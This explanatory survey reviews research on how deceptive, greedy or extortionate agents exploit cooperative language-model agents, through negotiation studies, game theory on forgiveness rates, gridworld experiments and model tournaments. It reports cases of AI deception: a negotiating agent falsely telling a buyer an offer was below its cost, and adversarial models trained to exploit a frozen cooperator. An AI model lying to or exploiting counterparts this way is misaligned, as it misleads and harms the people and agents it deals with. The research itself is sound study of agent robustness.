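# How deceptive and greedy agents exploit cooperative language-model agents

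## What it means for one agent to exploit another

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to take actions such as sending messages, making offers, placing orders and running other software. These agents increasingly bargain, share resources and solve problems together, often for people or companies with different interests. One agent exploits another when it gains at the other's expense because the other cooperates, concedes or believes what it is told. Researchers study exploitation in games, simulated markets and, more recently, real trade, and they are mostly concerned about agents that are trusting and agreeable by default.

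In spring 2025 the AI company Anthropic put one such agent, a version of its model Claude, in charge of a small store in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how employees talked the agent into discount codes over the office chat, and how it then lowered prices it had already quoted and gave away goods ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It also bought metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid. When an employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly every customer was staff, the agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The customers were people, many of them amusing themselves, but they persuaded the agent using only text messages, which another agent can also send.

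### How agents come to face one another

Shared technical standards now let agents with different owners find each other. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google launched in April 2025, an agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Other agents read the card and hand over tasks with no human arranging the exchange, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains. After a year, more than 150 organisations supported the protocol, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026). Such standards specify how agents communicate but do not ensure that their statements are true.

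Agents have also traded real goods on behalf of real people. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, 69 employees each received a budget of $100 and told Claude in an interview what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what price. Their agents then haggled with each other for a week in December 2025. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000.

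An agent in this position acts for a person, its principal, and deals with a co-agent, another agent in the same game, negotiation or task whose goals may differ. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a test of how well agents represent their users, compares the role to that of an attorney or estate agent, who owes a client care, loyalty and confidentiality. Even developers have not settled how hard such an agent should push. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

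Developers take a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and train it to follow instructions and please users. The resulting instruction-tuned model may be just as accommodating towards a rival, though developers rarely intend this. Anthropic speculated that training as a helpful assistant had made its shopkeeper agent far too willing to grant requests, but this explanation needs its own evidence.

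A cooperative agent, then, is one that by default acts for joint benefit and takes others at their word. Several findings fit the description:

- In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a small model playing a buyer, before any training in negotiation, disclosed its price limit or budget in 62% of its opening messages.
- O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, had people and agents strike non-binding deals in a conquest game. The agents accepted without a counteroffer 67.6% of the time, the people 56.3%. The agents were also the more reliable partners, which is a reminder that the trait is worth having in the right company.

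### The prisoner's dilemma in numbers

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. The standard two-player version is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each cell of the table gives the agent's payoff first and the co-agent's second.

| | Co-agent cooperates | Co-agent defects |
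|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent scores higher by defecting whatever its co-agent does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the co-agent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the co-agent defects. Yet if both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would each get by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than mutual cooperation, because each agent averages only 2.5.

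In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet for many rounds, so how an agent responds to a defection matters. Over ten rounds, two cooperators earn 30 points each. An agent that always cooperates earns nothing against one that always defects, while the defector earns 50. Tit-for-tat, the strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, does better against this defector. It loses the first round 0 to 5, then defects and earns 1 point in each of the remaining nine rounds, so the match ends 9 to 14. With a cooperative partner, it still earns 30.

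Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, define an agent as robust to exploitation if it stops cooperating once it has evidence that the other agent is uncooperative. Some language models show no such sensitivity to history. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, answering without step-by-step reasoning, cooperated in nearly every round of a prisoner's dilemma regardless of how many past rounds they could see. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell from 99% with one remembered round to 25% with eighty. A model that cooperates nearly 100% of the time could be a good partner or an easy victim, and only testing it against a defecting opponent can show which.

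### Three harms that need separate names

An agent can lose by conceding value, by believing falsehoods, or by continuing to cooperate after a betrayal. Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish these, but a remedy for one may not help with the others.

Conceding value is easiest to see in a sale. Each side has a reservation price, the worst price it would accept rather than walk away. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a bag of rice that the seller could sell elsewhere for 1 dollar and the buyer could buy elsewhere for 2. Any price between the two leaves both better off, and this range is called the zone of possible agreement. If the seller's cost is c, the buyer's value v and the price p, the seller gains p − c and the buyer gains v − p. The total, v − c, does not depend on the price, so every cent one side concedes goes to the other.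 A seller can settle at 1.05 without believing anything false, yet it gains only 5 cents while the buyer gains 95.

A false belief can do damage without any concession. In one negotiation that Erdogan and colleagues print in full, a seller with a cost of 22.4 told a buyer that an offer of 25 was below its cost, although its private reasoning shows that it had calculated the profit correctly. The buyer concluded in its own private reasoning that the cost was probably somewhat above 25, and raised its bid to 26. The seller refused that too, and both sides ended with nothing. This is a single case, so we can't tell whether the buyer would have bid differently without the lie. In Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), the office shopkeeper showed a similar weakness when it believed an employee who claimed, without proof, that a whole part of the company had voted for a certain name for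 the shopkeeper's new manager.

A buyer can partly trust a seller's misleading claims and still get a good price. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five models each bargain against a copy of itself. In one condition, the seller knew both reservation prices, while the buyer knew only the likely range of the seller's. A judge model rated the sellers' claims about their own limits as roughly "misleading but technically true", and rated the buyers as somewhere between critical and trusting. Yet those buyers took 58 to 70% of the gains, so an experimenter who measured only belief would have wrongly classed them as victims. Buyers who didn't know the seller's limit tended to open with very low bids, while the informed sellers opened with modest demands and then made concessions.

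The last harm occurs only when agents interact repeatedly. An agent may recognize that its partner has defected and still lose because it keeps cooperating. The usual measure is the forgiveness rate, the probability of cooperating immediately after the other player defects. Too low a rate is also harmful. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single defection by the other player. Theory can determine how forgiving a strategy can be without losing out.

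### Measuring the loss

Suppose an agent earns B with an ordinary co-agent and A with an adversary. Its loss to the adversary is B − A. The adversary's gain is what it earns by exploiting the agent minus what it would have earned by playing normally. A third measure is how A compares with what the agent would have had by walking away.

The ten-round example shows why one number is not enough to measure exploitation. Compared with mutual cooperation, the unconditional cooperator loses 30 points to the constant defector, who gains 20. Tit-for-tat loses 21 points, but its opponent also ends up 16 points worse off than if it had cooperated. Tit-for-tat is therefore harmed but not exploited, and a self-interested opponent would have reason to stop defecting. A player can't leave a prisoner's dilemma but can secure at least 10 points by defecting in every round. The unconditional cooperator falls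 10 points short of that minimum, while tit-for-tat falls only 1 point short.

The exploiter's gain also depends on the baseline used. Piche and colleagues built a game, Trust-and-Split, in which two agents exchange messages and then divide coins that are worth ten times as much to one of them as to the other. Agents trained to maximise the joint reward each earned 49.9 per round when playing each other. Against greedy agents, trained only for their own reward, they earned 17.5 while the greedy agents earned 50.6. The victim therefore lost 32.4 points, but most of that loss did not go to the greedy agent, which earned only 0.7 more than a cooperator does with another cooperator. Compared with the 27.5 that a greedy agent earns against another greedy agent, it gained 23.1.

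The crudest test of exploitation is whether a deal leaves an agent worse off than walking away, but agents can fail this test through their own mistakes, with no one deceiving them. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, 19.2% of the contracts reached by the weakest tier of models left a party worse off than no contract, compared with none for the flagship models. Stronger models can still make this mistake in other settings. In experiments by Erdogan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 bargained with copies of itself and tried 13 times in 270 negotiations to accept a price that would have lost it money. In 11 of those cases, it had concluded in its written reasoning that it should refuse. One buyer accepted 55 for an item worth 41.4 to it.

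Identifying exploitation requires a baseline, because if an agent bargains badly with everyone, its bad results against a liar are poor evidence that lying works on it. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), each of eight models ran one coffee roaster in a simulated market of six firms. Every firm pursued its own profit, yet three of the eight models earned less than a simple rule-based program, and one lost about $210. A firm that did nothing lost $2,806, so walking away is not always worth zero. Unequal skill can also reduce an agent's profit. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that weaker selling agents lost up to 14% of their profit compared with evenly matched pairs.

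Microsoft's benchmark scores an agent from 0, where the counterpart takes all the available value, to 1, where the user does. In the marketplace task, all four models scored close to zero with an ordinary seller. The models that did not refuse to deal with sellers instructed to manipulate them scored about the same. This is weak evidence that they can resist manipulation, because the scale stops at zero and agents that have already given away nearly all the value have little left to lose. In the meeting-scheduling task, scores with an ordinary counterpart were higher, though still below the midpoint, which left more room for a drop. Three of the four models scored substantially lower when the counterpart was adversarial.

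The second phase of Anthropic's shop is consistent with the scheduling result. With newer models and better tools, the agent became reliable at good-faith business and set profitable prices, but adversarial testers could still take advantage of it.

### How strong an adversary each kind of study supplies

A fixed adversary follows a set rule, such as defecting in every round. It takes little compute to run and is exactly repeatable, which makes it the right tool for measuring forgiveness. However, it does not look for weaknesses, so it may miss the ones a cleverer opponent would find.

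A prompted adversary is a language model instructed in its prompt to be greedy or deceptive. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), for example, prompted the seller in one condition to use threats and harsh language. Such an opponent can improvise, but its instructions and skill limit how much harm it can do. The sellers in *Used Car Salesbots?* misled freely and still got poor prices, which suggests that this limit can be severe.

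A trained adversary has learned by reinforcement learning against the agent it is meant to exploit. It learns by trial and error, with its own payoff as the reward. Piche and colleagues trained a model of 7 billion parameters against a frozen copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one, and the gap in reward then widened.

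Training of this kind approximates a best response, the policy that scores highest against a given, unchanging opponent. The best response to an unconditional cooperator is to defect throughout. The best response to tit-for-tat over exactly ten rounds is to cooperate nine times and defect in the last, which scores 32 to tit-for-tat's 27. Constant defection lowers tit-for-tat's score much further but also greatly lowers the defector's own, so the most damaging opponent may not be the highest-scoring one. Piche and colleagues note that a worst-case guarantee is not straightforward to define outside zero-sum games, and this is part of the reason. If a trained opponent fails to find a weakness, a longer or better training run might still find one.

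The other study designs either reuse these opponents or do without them. Theorists can calculate an exact best response for simple games, and studies in gridworlds (simple tiled environments) let small reinforcement learners adapt to each other, but the agents in either case need not resemble language models. Comparisons of a base model with its instruction-tuned version change the victim and keep the opponent fixed, so their results depend on how strong that opponent is. Observations of real use include adversaries with real motives, but their skill is unknown and there is usually no baseline. The staff who tested Anthropic's shop, for example, were inventive but eventually lost interest. Tests of remedies depend most on the choice of opponent, because an agent that has learned to stop cooperating with constant defectors may still lose to an opponent trained against it.

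## What theory and gridworld experiments lead one to expect

Forgiveness rates range from zero for tit-for-tat to one for an unconditional cooperator, and most agents fall in between. For the iterated prisoner's dilemma, simple arithmetic gives the rate above which the other player gains by cheating.

### How much forgiveness the game tolerates

Suppose an agent always cooperates after its co-agent cooperates, and cooperates with probability q after its co-agent defects. The payoffs are the 5, 3, 1 and 0 used above, there is no known last round, and all rounds count equally.

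A co-agent that defects once and then returns to cooperation earns 5 in the round of the defection. In the next round it earns 3 if the agent forgives, which happens with probability q, and 0 if the agent retaliates, for an average of 3q. After that, the agent is responding to a cooperative move, so both cooperate again. Over the two rounds the co-agent earns 5 + 3q on average, compared with 6 for cooperating in both, so a single defection earns more when q exceeds 1/3.

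A co-agent that defects in every round gets 5 when the agent forgives and 1 when it doesn't, which averages 5q + 1 − q. That beats the 3 points of mutual cooperation once q exceeds 1/2. Other plans fall between these two:

| Co-agent's plan | Average per round | Pays when | At q = 0.4 | At q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | – | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Defect once, cooperate once, repeat | (5 + 3q) / 2 | q > 1/3 | 3.10 | 3.55 |
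| Defect twice, cooperate once, repeat | (6 + 7q) / 3 | q > 3/7 | 2.93 | 3.63 |
| Always defect | 1 + 4q | q > 1/2 | 2.60 | 3.80 |

When q is below 1/3, no strategy can earn an opponent more than 3 points a round, because the agent reacts only to the last move. When q is between 1/3 and 1/2, whether the agent looks exploitable depends on the opponent used to test it. For example, an agent with q = 0.4 looks safe against a constant defector, which earns 2.6 points a round, less than the 3 it would earn by cooperating. But an opponent that alternates between cooperating and defecting earns 3.1 and leaves the agent with 2.1.

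Both assumptions about time matter a little. An agent that knows which round is last gains by defecting in it, whatever the forgiveness rate, as in the ten-round match against tit-for-tat. If each round counts for 4% less than the one before, the lower threshold drops from 0.33 to about 0.31.

For other payoffs, write T for the temptation to defect on a cooperator, R for the reward of mutual cooperation, P for the punishment of mutual defection and S for the sucker's payoff. The highest safe forgiveness rate is then

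min { 1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P) }.

The first term comes from the single defection and the second from permanent defection. The software library egttools uses this formula for its version of generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates after every cooperative move and forgives a fixed share of defections. If the temptation payoff is 4 instead of 5, both terms equal 2/3. An agent that forgives 60% of defections is therefore safe when the payoff is 4 but exploitable when it is 5, so forgiveness rates from experiments with different payoffs are hard to compare.

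### Why forgive at all

Forgiveness helps because players make mistakes. When one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns retaliating and average 2.5 points each, and a second accident can lock them into mutual defection. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat does drastically worse even at arbitrarily low levels of noise. Some unconditional generosity fixes this, and Molander found that a player can be generous in this way without risking exploitation. If each player forgives a defection with probability q = 1/3, an accidental defection leads on average to only two more before cooperation resumes, provided neither player makes another mistake in the meantime.

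Nowak and Sigmund reached the same figure of 1/3 in 1992 by simulating evolution. They let 100 strategies compete, each with its own probabilities of cooperating after the other player cooperated and after the other player defected, and made all of them slightly unreliable. Strategies that scored well grew more common. In most runs, constant defection took over. When the starting mix included something close to tit-for-tat, the defectors did well at first, but they ran out of unconditional cooperators to exploit and the reciprocators overtook them. A strategy that forgave about one defection in three then displaced tit-for-tat.

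Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, repeated the simulation with 121 strategies. A near-perfect tit-for-tat had nearly eliminated the defectors by the 250th generation, and players that forgave about 30% of defections eventually replaced it. Generosity succeeded only once defectors were rare, so this result is a poor guide for an agent that still expects to meet some.

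The safe rate also depends on who meets whom. When Grim put the strategies on a grid where players met only their neighbours, the best forgiveness rate rose to about 2/3, although a constant defector would earn 3.67 a round from such a player. Clusters of generous players can prosper together, but a lone generous agent among strangers does not have that support. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* deals with players whose experience with one partner affects how they treat another. The more partners they have and the stronger this effect is, the less generous they can be and still withstand a single constant defector.

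### Extortion

A cheat need not defect openly. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered a family of strategies that cooperate much of the time and still take an unfair share. An extortioner chooses four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. If it chooses them correctly, its long-run gain over the mutual-defection payoff is a fixed multiple of its opponent's gain, whatever the opponent does. With a multiple of 3 and the usual payoffs,

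extortioner's score − 1 = 3 × (opponent's score − 1).

One strategy that enforces this cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after only the opponent has defected, 7/26 after only the extortioner has defected, and 0 after mutual defection. Any increase in the opponent's score raises the extortioner's by three times as much. The opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns it 1.91 points a round and the extortioner 3.73.

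Press and Dyson also simulated an opponent that improved its strategy in small steps against an extortioner using a multiple of 5. In all ten runs they show, the extortioner reached its maximum score of 3.94, while the opponent got 1.59. An opponent that considers only its own score will give in. Refusing makes sense only for a player who thinks the extortioner might back down. But a greedier extortioner gives its opponent less reason to cooperate, because as the multiple grows, the opponent's reward for cooperating falls towards the 1 point it would get from mutual defection.

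Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family, with a multiple of 1. It keeps the two players' long-run scores equal, so against an extortioner both end up with 1 point a round, and the extortioner would have done better to cooperate. People are less strict than tit-for-tat. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than the mutual-cooperation score. Extortionate programs outperformed generous ones when the game was long enough and the subjects knew they were playing a computer.

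### What small reinforcement learners did

The calculations give the best strategies, but a learning agent may not find them. Before language models, researchers studied this with small neural networks that started from random behaviour and learned from reward alone. When each network pursued only its own reward, the usual result was mutual defection. Piche and colleagues trace this finding to 1996 work by Sandholm and Crites.

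*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reproduced mutual defection between independent learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player received −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, and the learners could calculate exactly how any small change in strategy would affect their reward. Over 50 training runs, they averaged −1.98 a round. This probably happened because a randomly initialised opponent hardly reacts to what the other player does, so defecting is the best response, and both players learn to defect before either learns to retaliate.

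A matrix game reduces cooperation to a choice between two actions. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, moved the problem into gridworlds, where agents must learn to cooperate or defect through long series of movements. In their game Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each, which grow back after a delay. A player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival for a while. Firing earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often if apples had been scarce during training and less often if apples had been plentiful.

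The researchers then matched peaceful agents with aggressive ones. In most of the settings that turned out to be social dilemmas, the payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma. An aggressive agent earned more against a peaceful agent than another peaceful agent did. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, but a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one had none. The peaceful agent had learned its behavior in an environment that gave it little reason to fight, and keeping that behavior against an aggressive agent greatly reduced its earnings.

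Larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering, but they hunted together more often in Wolfpack, where two wolves earn more by catching their prey together. Leibo and colleagues explain both results by larger networks being better at learning difficult behaviour. Aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting as a pair is harder than hunting alone. So these experiments give no reason to expect more capable agents to be either kinder or greedier in general.

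Later gridworlds involved larger groups. In Clean Up, players harvest from an orchard that stops producing if a nearby river gets too dirty. Whoever leaves to clean the river loses harvesting time, while everyone benefits. In Commons Harvest, a patch of apples never regrows once someone has taken the last one. An agent can cheat in these games without a weapon, by leaving the cleaning or the restraint to others. Researchers still use such games, and *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds a set of them to run faster.

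### Cooperators among strangers

Agents that train together can look cooperative simply because they have never played with anyone else. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) tested for this in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. They trained groups of agents in 21 gridworld games, for a billion steps each, and then placed them among unfamiliar co-players in more than 80 scenarios. The agents already knew the game and could not learn during the test, so only their co-players were new to them.

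Some of the agents had trained on their own reward, and others had trained on a reward shared by the whole group, which the researchers call prosocial. In two games, the prosocial versions of two algorithms did about as well in training as the selfish versions, but when playing with strangers, they fell closer to the level of random play. The researchers attribute this to the prosocial agents having learned only to cooperate, which made them "exploitable by defectors at test time".

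This is the most direct evidence from gridworlds that cooperation learned among cooperators is fragile, but it has two limitations. Prosocial agents also did worse for an unrelated reason, because a shared reward makes it hard for each agent to learn which of its own actions helped. And one of the two games was a stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation is the best outcome for both players. In the standard payoffs, defecting against a cooperator hurts the cooperator badly but earns the defector only 3, when cooperating would have earned 4.

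Training agents to be selfish did not solve the problem either. In Clean Up, only the prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random. Prosocial agents were easy to exploit, but across the suite, unfamiliar co-players also tended to earn more with them than with selfish agents.

In the same study, researchers trained each "exploiter" directly on a single test scenario, for up to a billion steps, to estimate the highest score anyone could reach. The exploiters often got the top score, but sometimes failed to. In some competitive games, the co-players were too strong for a beginner to learn against. In Clean Up and Commons Harvest, the exploiters' selfishness limited their scores where the game required cooperation. Because the co-players varied, this was not a clean test of attacks on cooperators, but it does show that a learner can miss a better strategy even after extensive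 practice.

### Learning to reciprocate

One way to protect a cooperator is to build in retaliation by hand. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained one policy to cooperate and another to defect, and had their agent switch between the two in the manner of tit-for-tat. Foerster and colleagues wanted reciprocity to emerge from self-interest instead. Their method, LOLA, changes what an agent takes into account when it learns. An ordinary learner adjusts its own parameters θ₁ to raise its expected reward V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating the opponent's parameters θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent raises

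V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the step it expects the opponent to take when the opponent next learns. This adds a term to the agent's update that combines two effects: how its own behaviour alters what the opponent learns, and how much that change is worth to the agent. Retaliation now has a value, because an opponent that loses by defecting learns to defect less.

Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 points a round in the prisoner's dilemma, close to full cooperation. Foerster and colleagues put the probability that they played tit-for-tat at 81%, against 20.8% for independent learners. The method also worked in the Coin Game, a gridworld where a player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin was their colour. Independent learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour, though this fell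 to about 60% when they had to infer the opponent's parameters from its behaviour.

Against an independent learner, a LOLA agent earned −1.28 and its opponent −1.54. Both did better than two independent learners playing each other, who earned −1.99 each, but the LOLA agent gained about one and a half times as much as its opponent. This is a milder form of the unequal split that an extortioner imposes. Foerster and colleagues then tried to exploit LOLA with an opponent that anticipated LOLA's learning. It earned −1.17, less than the −1.04 it would have earned by using plain LOLA.

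That is encouraging, but the attacker searched only by taking small steps toward higher reward, and Foerster and colleagues expected that a broader search might succeed. *COLA (2022)* describes another weakness, which is that LOLA agents behave "arrogantly" by assuming that they can shape an opponent without adapting to the opponent's attempts to shape them. According to Piche and colleagues, LOLA also needs too much compute to run on a language model, so they use a successor called Advantage Alignment that needs less.

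### From small learners to language models

A gridworld agent's only cooperative habits are those it learned in the game. A language model was trained on a vast amount of human writing, including norms of fairness and a good deal about the prisoner's dilemma, so it may cooperate or retaliate in a game it was never trained to play. It may also recognise the game and give the textbook answer, which is why Piche and colleagues removed the game's name and labelled the moves A and B.

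Language models can also talk freely, whereas the Melting Pot games did not include language. Their messages are often cheap talk, meaning that they don't directly affect payoffs and bind no one, but they can still change behaviour. Suppose an agent forgives 20% of defections, and 60% of those that come with an apology. The 20% rate is safe against a co-agent that defects silently, but one that defects, apologises, cooperates once and then repeats the cycle earns 3.4 points a round.

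A deployed model usually does no further training on the game it is playing. It can adapt only to what is in the conversation, so an opponent can't steer it by influencing the model's parameter updates, as LOLA does. But an adversary with access to the model can practise against it indefinitely while the model stays the same.

With those differences in mind, the theory and the small learners suggest three propositions to test on language models:

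1. Cooperation learned among cooperators survives contact with a cheat, and the cheat profits from it. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a forgiveness rate above 1/2 would confirm this even against a constant defector. A rate between 1/3 and 1/2 would leave the agent open to an opponent that alternates.
2. An opponent trained against a frozen cooperator finds the weakness. It should end up earning more than it would by cooperating.
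3. Conditional cooperation removes most of the loss. Some will remain, as it did for tit-for-tat in the ten-round matches.

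## Fixed opponents: how long language models forgive a repeated defector

An experimenter can measure a model's forgiveness rate by having it play against a known rule and counting how often it cooperates immediately after the opponent defects. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a rate above 1/3 lets an opponent earn more by alternating between cooperation and defection than by always cooperating. Above 1/2, constant defection also earns more than always cooperating.

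In each round, the model reads a prompt containing the payoffs and a log of earlier moves, then chooses a move. Many researchers hide the game's name, as Piche and colleagues did. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, models choose between blue and yellow. Giving every model the same opponents makes comparisons fair, so *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses 13 rule-based opponents, ranging from one that always cooperates to one that punishes each new defection for longer than the last.

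### Two early studies that disagree

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's open models Llama 2 and Llama 3. Each game lasted 100 rounds, against an opponent that cooperated at random with a probability fixed for that game and varied from 0 to 1 across games. The researchers first quizzed the models on the rules and the record of play, and the models answered most kinds of question correctly at least 80% of the time.

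Llama 2 hardly ever cooperated with opponents that defected in at least 60% of rounds, but almost always cooperated with those that defected in fewer than about 30%. GPT-3.5's cooperation changed more gradually with the opponent's defection rate, and it cooperated in 20 to 40% of rounds even with opponents that mostly defected. Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds unless the opponent never defected. The study's forgiveness index is not directly comparable with these thresholds because it also counts the times a model kept defecting after its opponent had returned to cooperation.

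A random opponent is a poor test of whether forgiveness helps, because its moves don't depend on what the model does. Against one that cooperates 70% of the time, a model earns an average of 2.1 points a round by cooperating and 3.8 by defecting. Forgiving such an opponent always loses points, although the model has no evidence of this at the start.

Llama 2's response to a constant defector also depended on how much of the match it could see. It stopped cooperating after 5 to 10 rounds. It kept defecting when it could see only the last ten rounds, but when it could see the whole match, it gradually began cooperating again and cooperated fully after round 50. A ten-round experiment would have missed this change. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, by contrast, cooperated about as much however far back they could see.

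Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, found GPT-4 unforgiving rather than too forgiving. Their opponent defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in the other nine, and GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. Never forgiving is safe whatever the payoffs. GPT-4's defection may also have been good calculation, because constant defection earns the most against an opponent that cooperates regardless. When the researchers told GPT-4 exactly what the opponent would do, it defected in every round.

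Telling GPT-4 in the prompt that the other player sometimes made mistakes was enough to make it start cooperating again in round 3, exactly when tit-for-tat would have. The hint therefore made GPT-4 reciprocate without making it easy to exploit.

### Rates measured in tournaments

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) offers the best comparison with theory. It used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and reports how often each model cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. In the main tournaments, language models and ten classic rules all played each other, and players with higher scores gained copies in the next phase. Each round had a set chance of being the last.

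When that chance was 10%, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini cooperated after 16% of betrayals (rounds in which it had cooperated and its opponent had defected) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash after 3%, both well below 1/3.

The only players in a later tournament were three language models, a rule-based player that tries to infer its opponent's strategy, and a random player. There, gpt-4o-mini forgave 47% of betrayals, triple its earlier rate, possibly because betrayals more often interrupted a long run of cooperation. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, forgave 63%, while Gemini forgave 9%.

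By the simple thresholds, gpt-4o-mini should lose to an alternating opponent, and Claude 3 Haiku should lose to both an alternating opponent and a constant defector. But the thresholds assume that a model resumes cooperation as soon as its opponent does. gpt-4o-mini cooperated only 32% of the time after rounds in which it had defected and its opponent had cooperated. The table shows what an opponent would earn per round in a long match if each model followed its four measured averages.

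| Opponent's plan | Against gpt-4o-mini | Against Claude 3 Haiku | Against Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2.96 | 2.94 | 2.86 |
| Alternate | 2.09 | 3.08 | 1.24 |
| Always defect | 1.94 | 3.06 | 1.57 |

An agent doesn't benefit from cheating gpt-4o-mini, despite the model's 47%, because gpt-4o-mini is slow to stop retaliating. It gains only about 5% by cheating Claude 3 Haiku, but Claude would lose much more, as its score would fall from 3.04 with a constant cooperator to 0.49 with a constant defector.

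No one ran those matches, because the three-model tournament included neither an alternating player nor a constant defector. Claude's forgiveness did not visibly hurt it in the tournament. Each player started with four copies, and Claude finished with five, compared with six for Gemini and three for gpt-4o-mini.

A model can also lose badly without forgiving any defections. When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, gpt-4o-mini cooperated in 96% of its moves and Gemini in 2%. Gemini grew from two copies to sixteen, while gpt-4o-mini had no copies left by the third phase. Matches lasted 1.3 rounds on average, so most ended before either player could respond to the other's first move. gpt-4o-mini's mistake was opening with cooperation when there would probably be no second round. According to *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), earlier experiments with GPT-4 also found that it ignored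 the chance of the game continuing, which is the strongest influence on whether people cooperate.

### Strategies written in advance

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), models wrote a complete strategy before play instead of choosing each move. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote cooperative, aggressive and neutral strategies, 25 of each for every prompt style. GPT-4o then turned them into programs that played 1,000-round matches with the standard payoffs. An owner can inspect such a program before using it, which is not possible when a model chooses its moves during play.

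When GPT-4o's cooperative strategies played its aggressive ones, the cooperative strategies cooperated in 37% of rounds and their opponents in 26%. Those figures imply a forgiveness rate between 0.15, if the cooperative strategies always returned cooperation, and 0.50, if they never did. Most of the cooperative strategies resembled tit-for-tat, so the true rate is probably near 0.15. They earned 1.55 points a round, and their aggressive opponents earned 2.09. Two cooperative strategies playing each other earned 3.00 each, so the aggressive strategies considerably reduced their opponents' earnings but would have earned more themselves by cooperating.

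Claude's cooperative strategies scored almost as well as its aggressive ones, with 1.41 points against 1.42. Unlike GPT-4o's, they often compared their own running total with their opponent's, which may have helped them detect when they were losing. The prompt also made a large difference. When prompted to criticise and rewrite its own drafts, GPT-4o produced cooperative and aggressive strategies whose scores differed by only 0.04 (2.53 against 2.57), a smaller gap than before.

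Models also do well against larger sets of fixed strategies. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), they played in a tournament with 240 classic strategies and performed about as well as the best of these. A model with a good average score could still have a weakness that only a few opponents would exploit.

### Playing against extortioners

Constant defectors are easy to recognise, so Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) used subtler opponents in *SODE*. Two of the four followed extortionate strategies of the kind Press and Dyson discovered, and the other two followed generous ones. Five small open models played 30-round games with the standard payoffs.

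The study reports the difference between a model's cooperation rate after a betrayal and its rate after mutual cooperation, which only puts limits on how often the model forgives. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B cooperated 93 percentage points less after a betrayal, so it forgave at most 7% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B cooperated 28 points more, so it forgave at least 28% of the time and quite possibly more than a third. Google's Gemma-3-12B cooperated only 14 points less, which is compatible with almost any forgiveness rate up to 86%.

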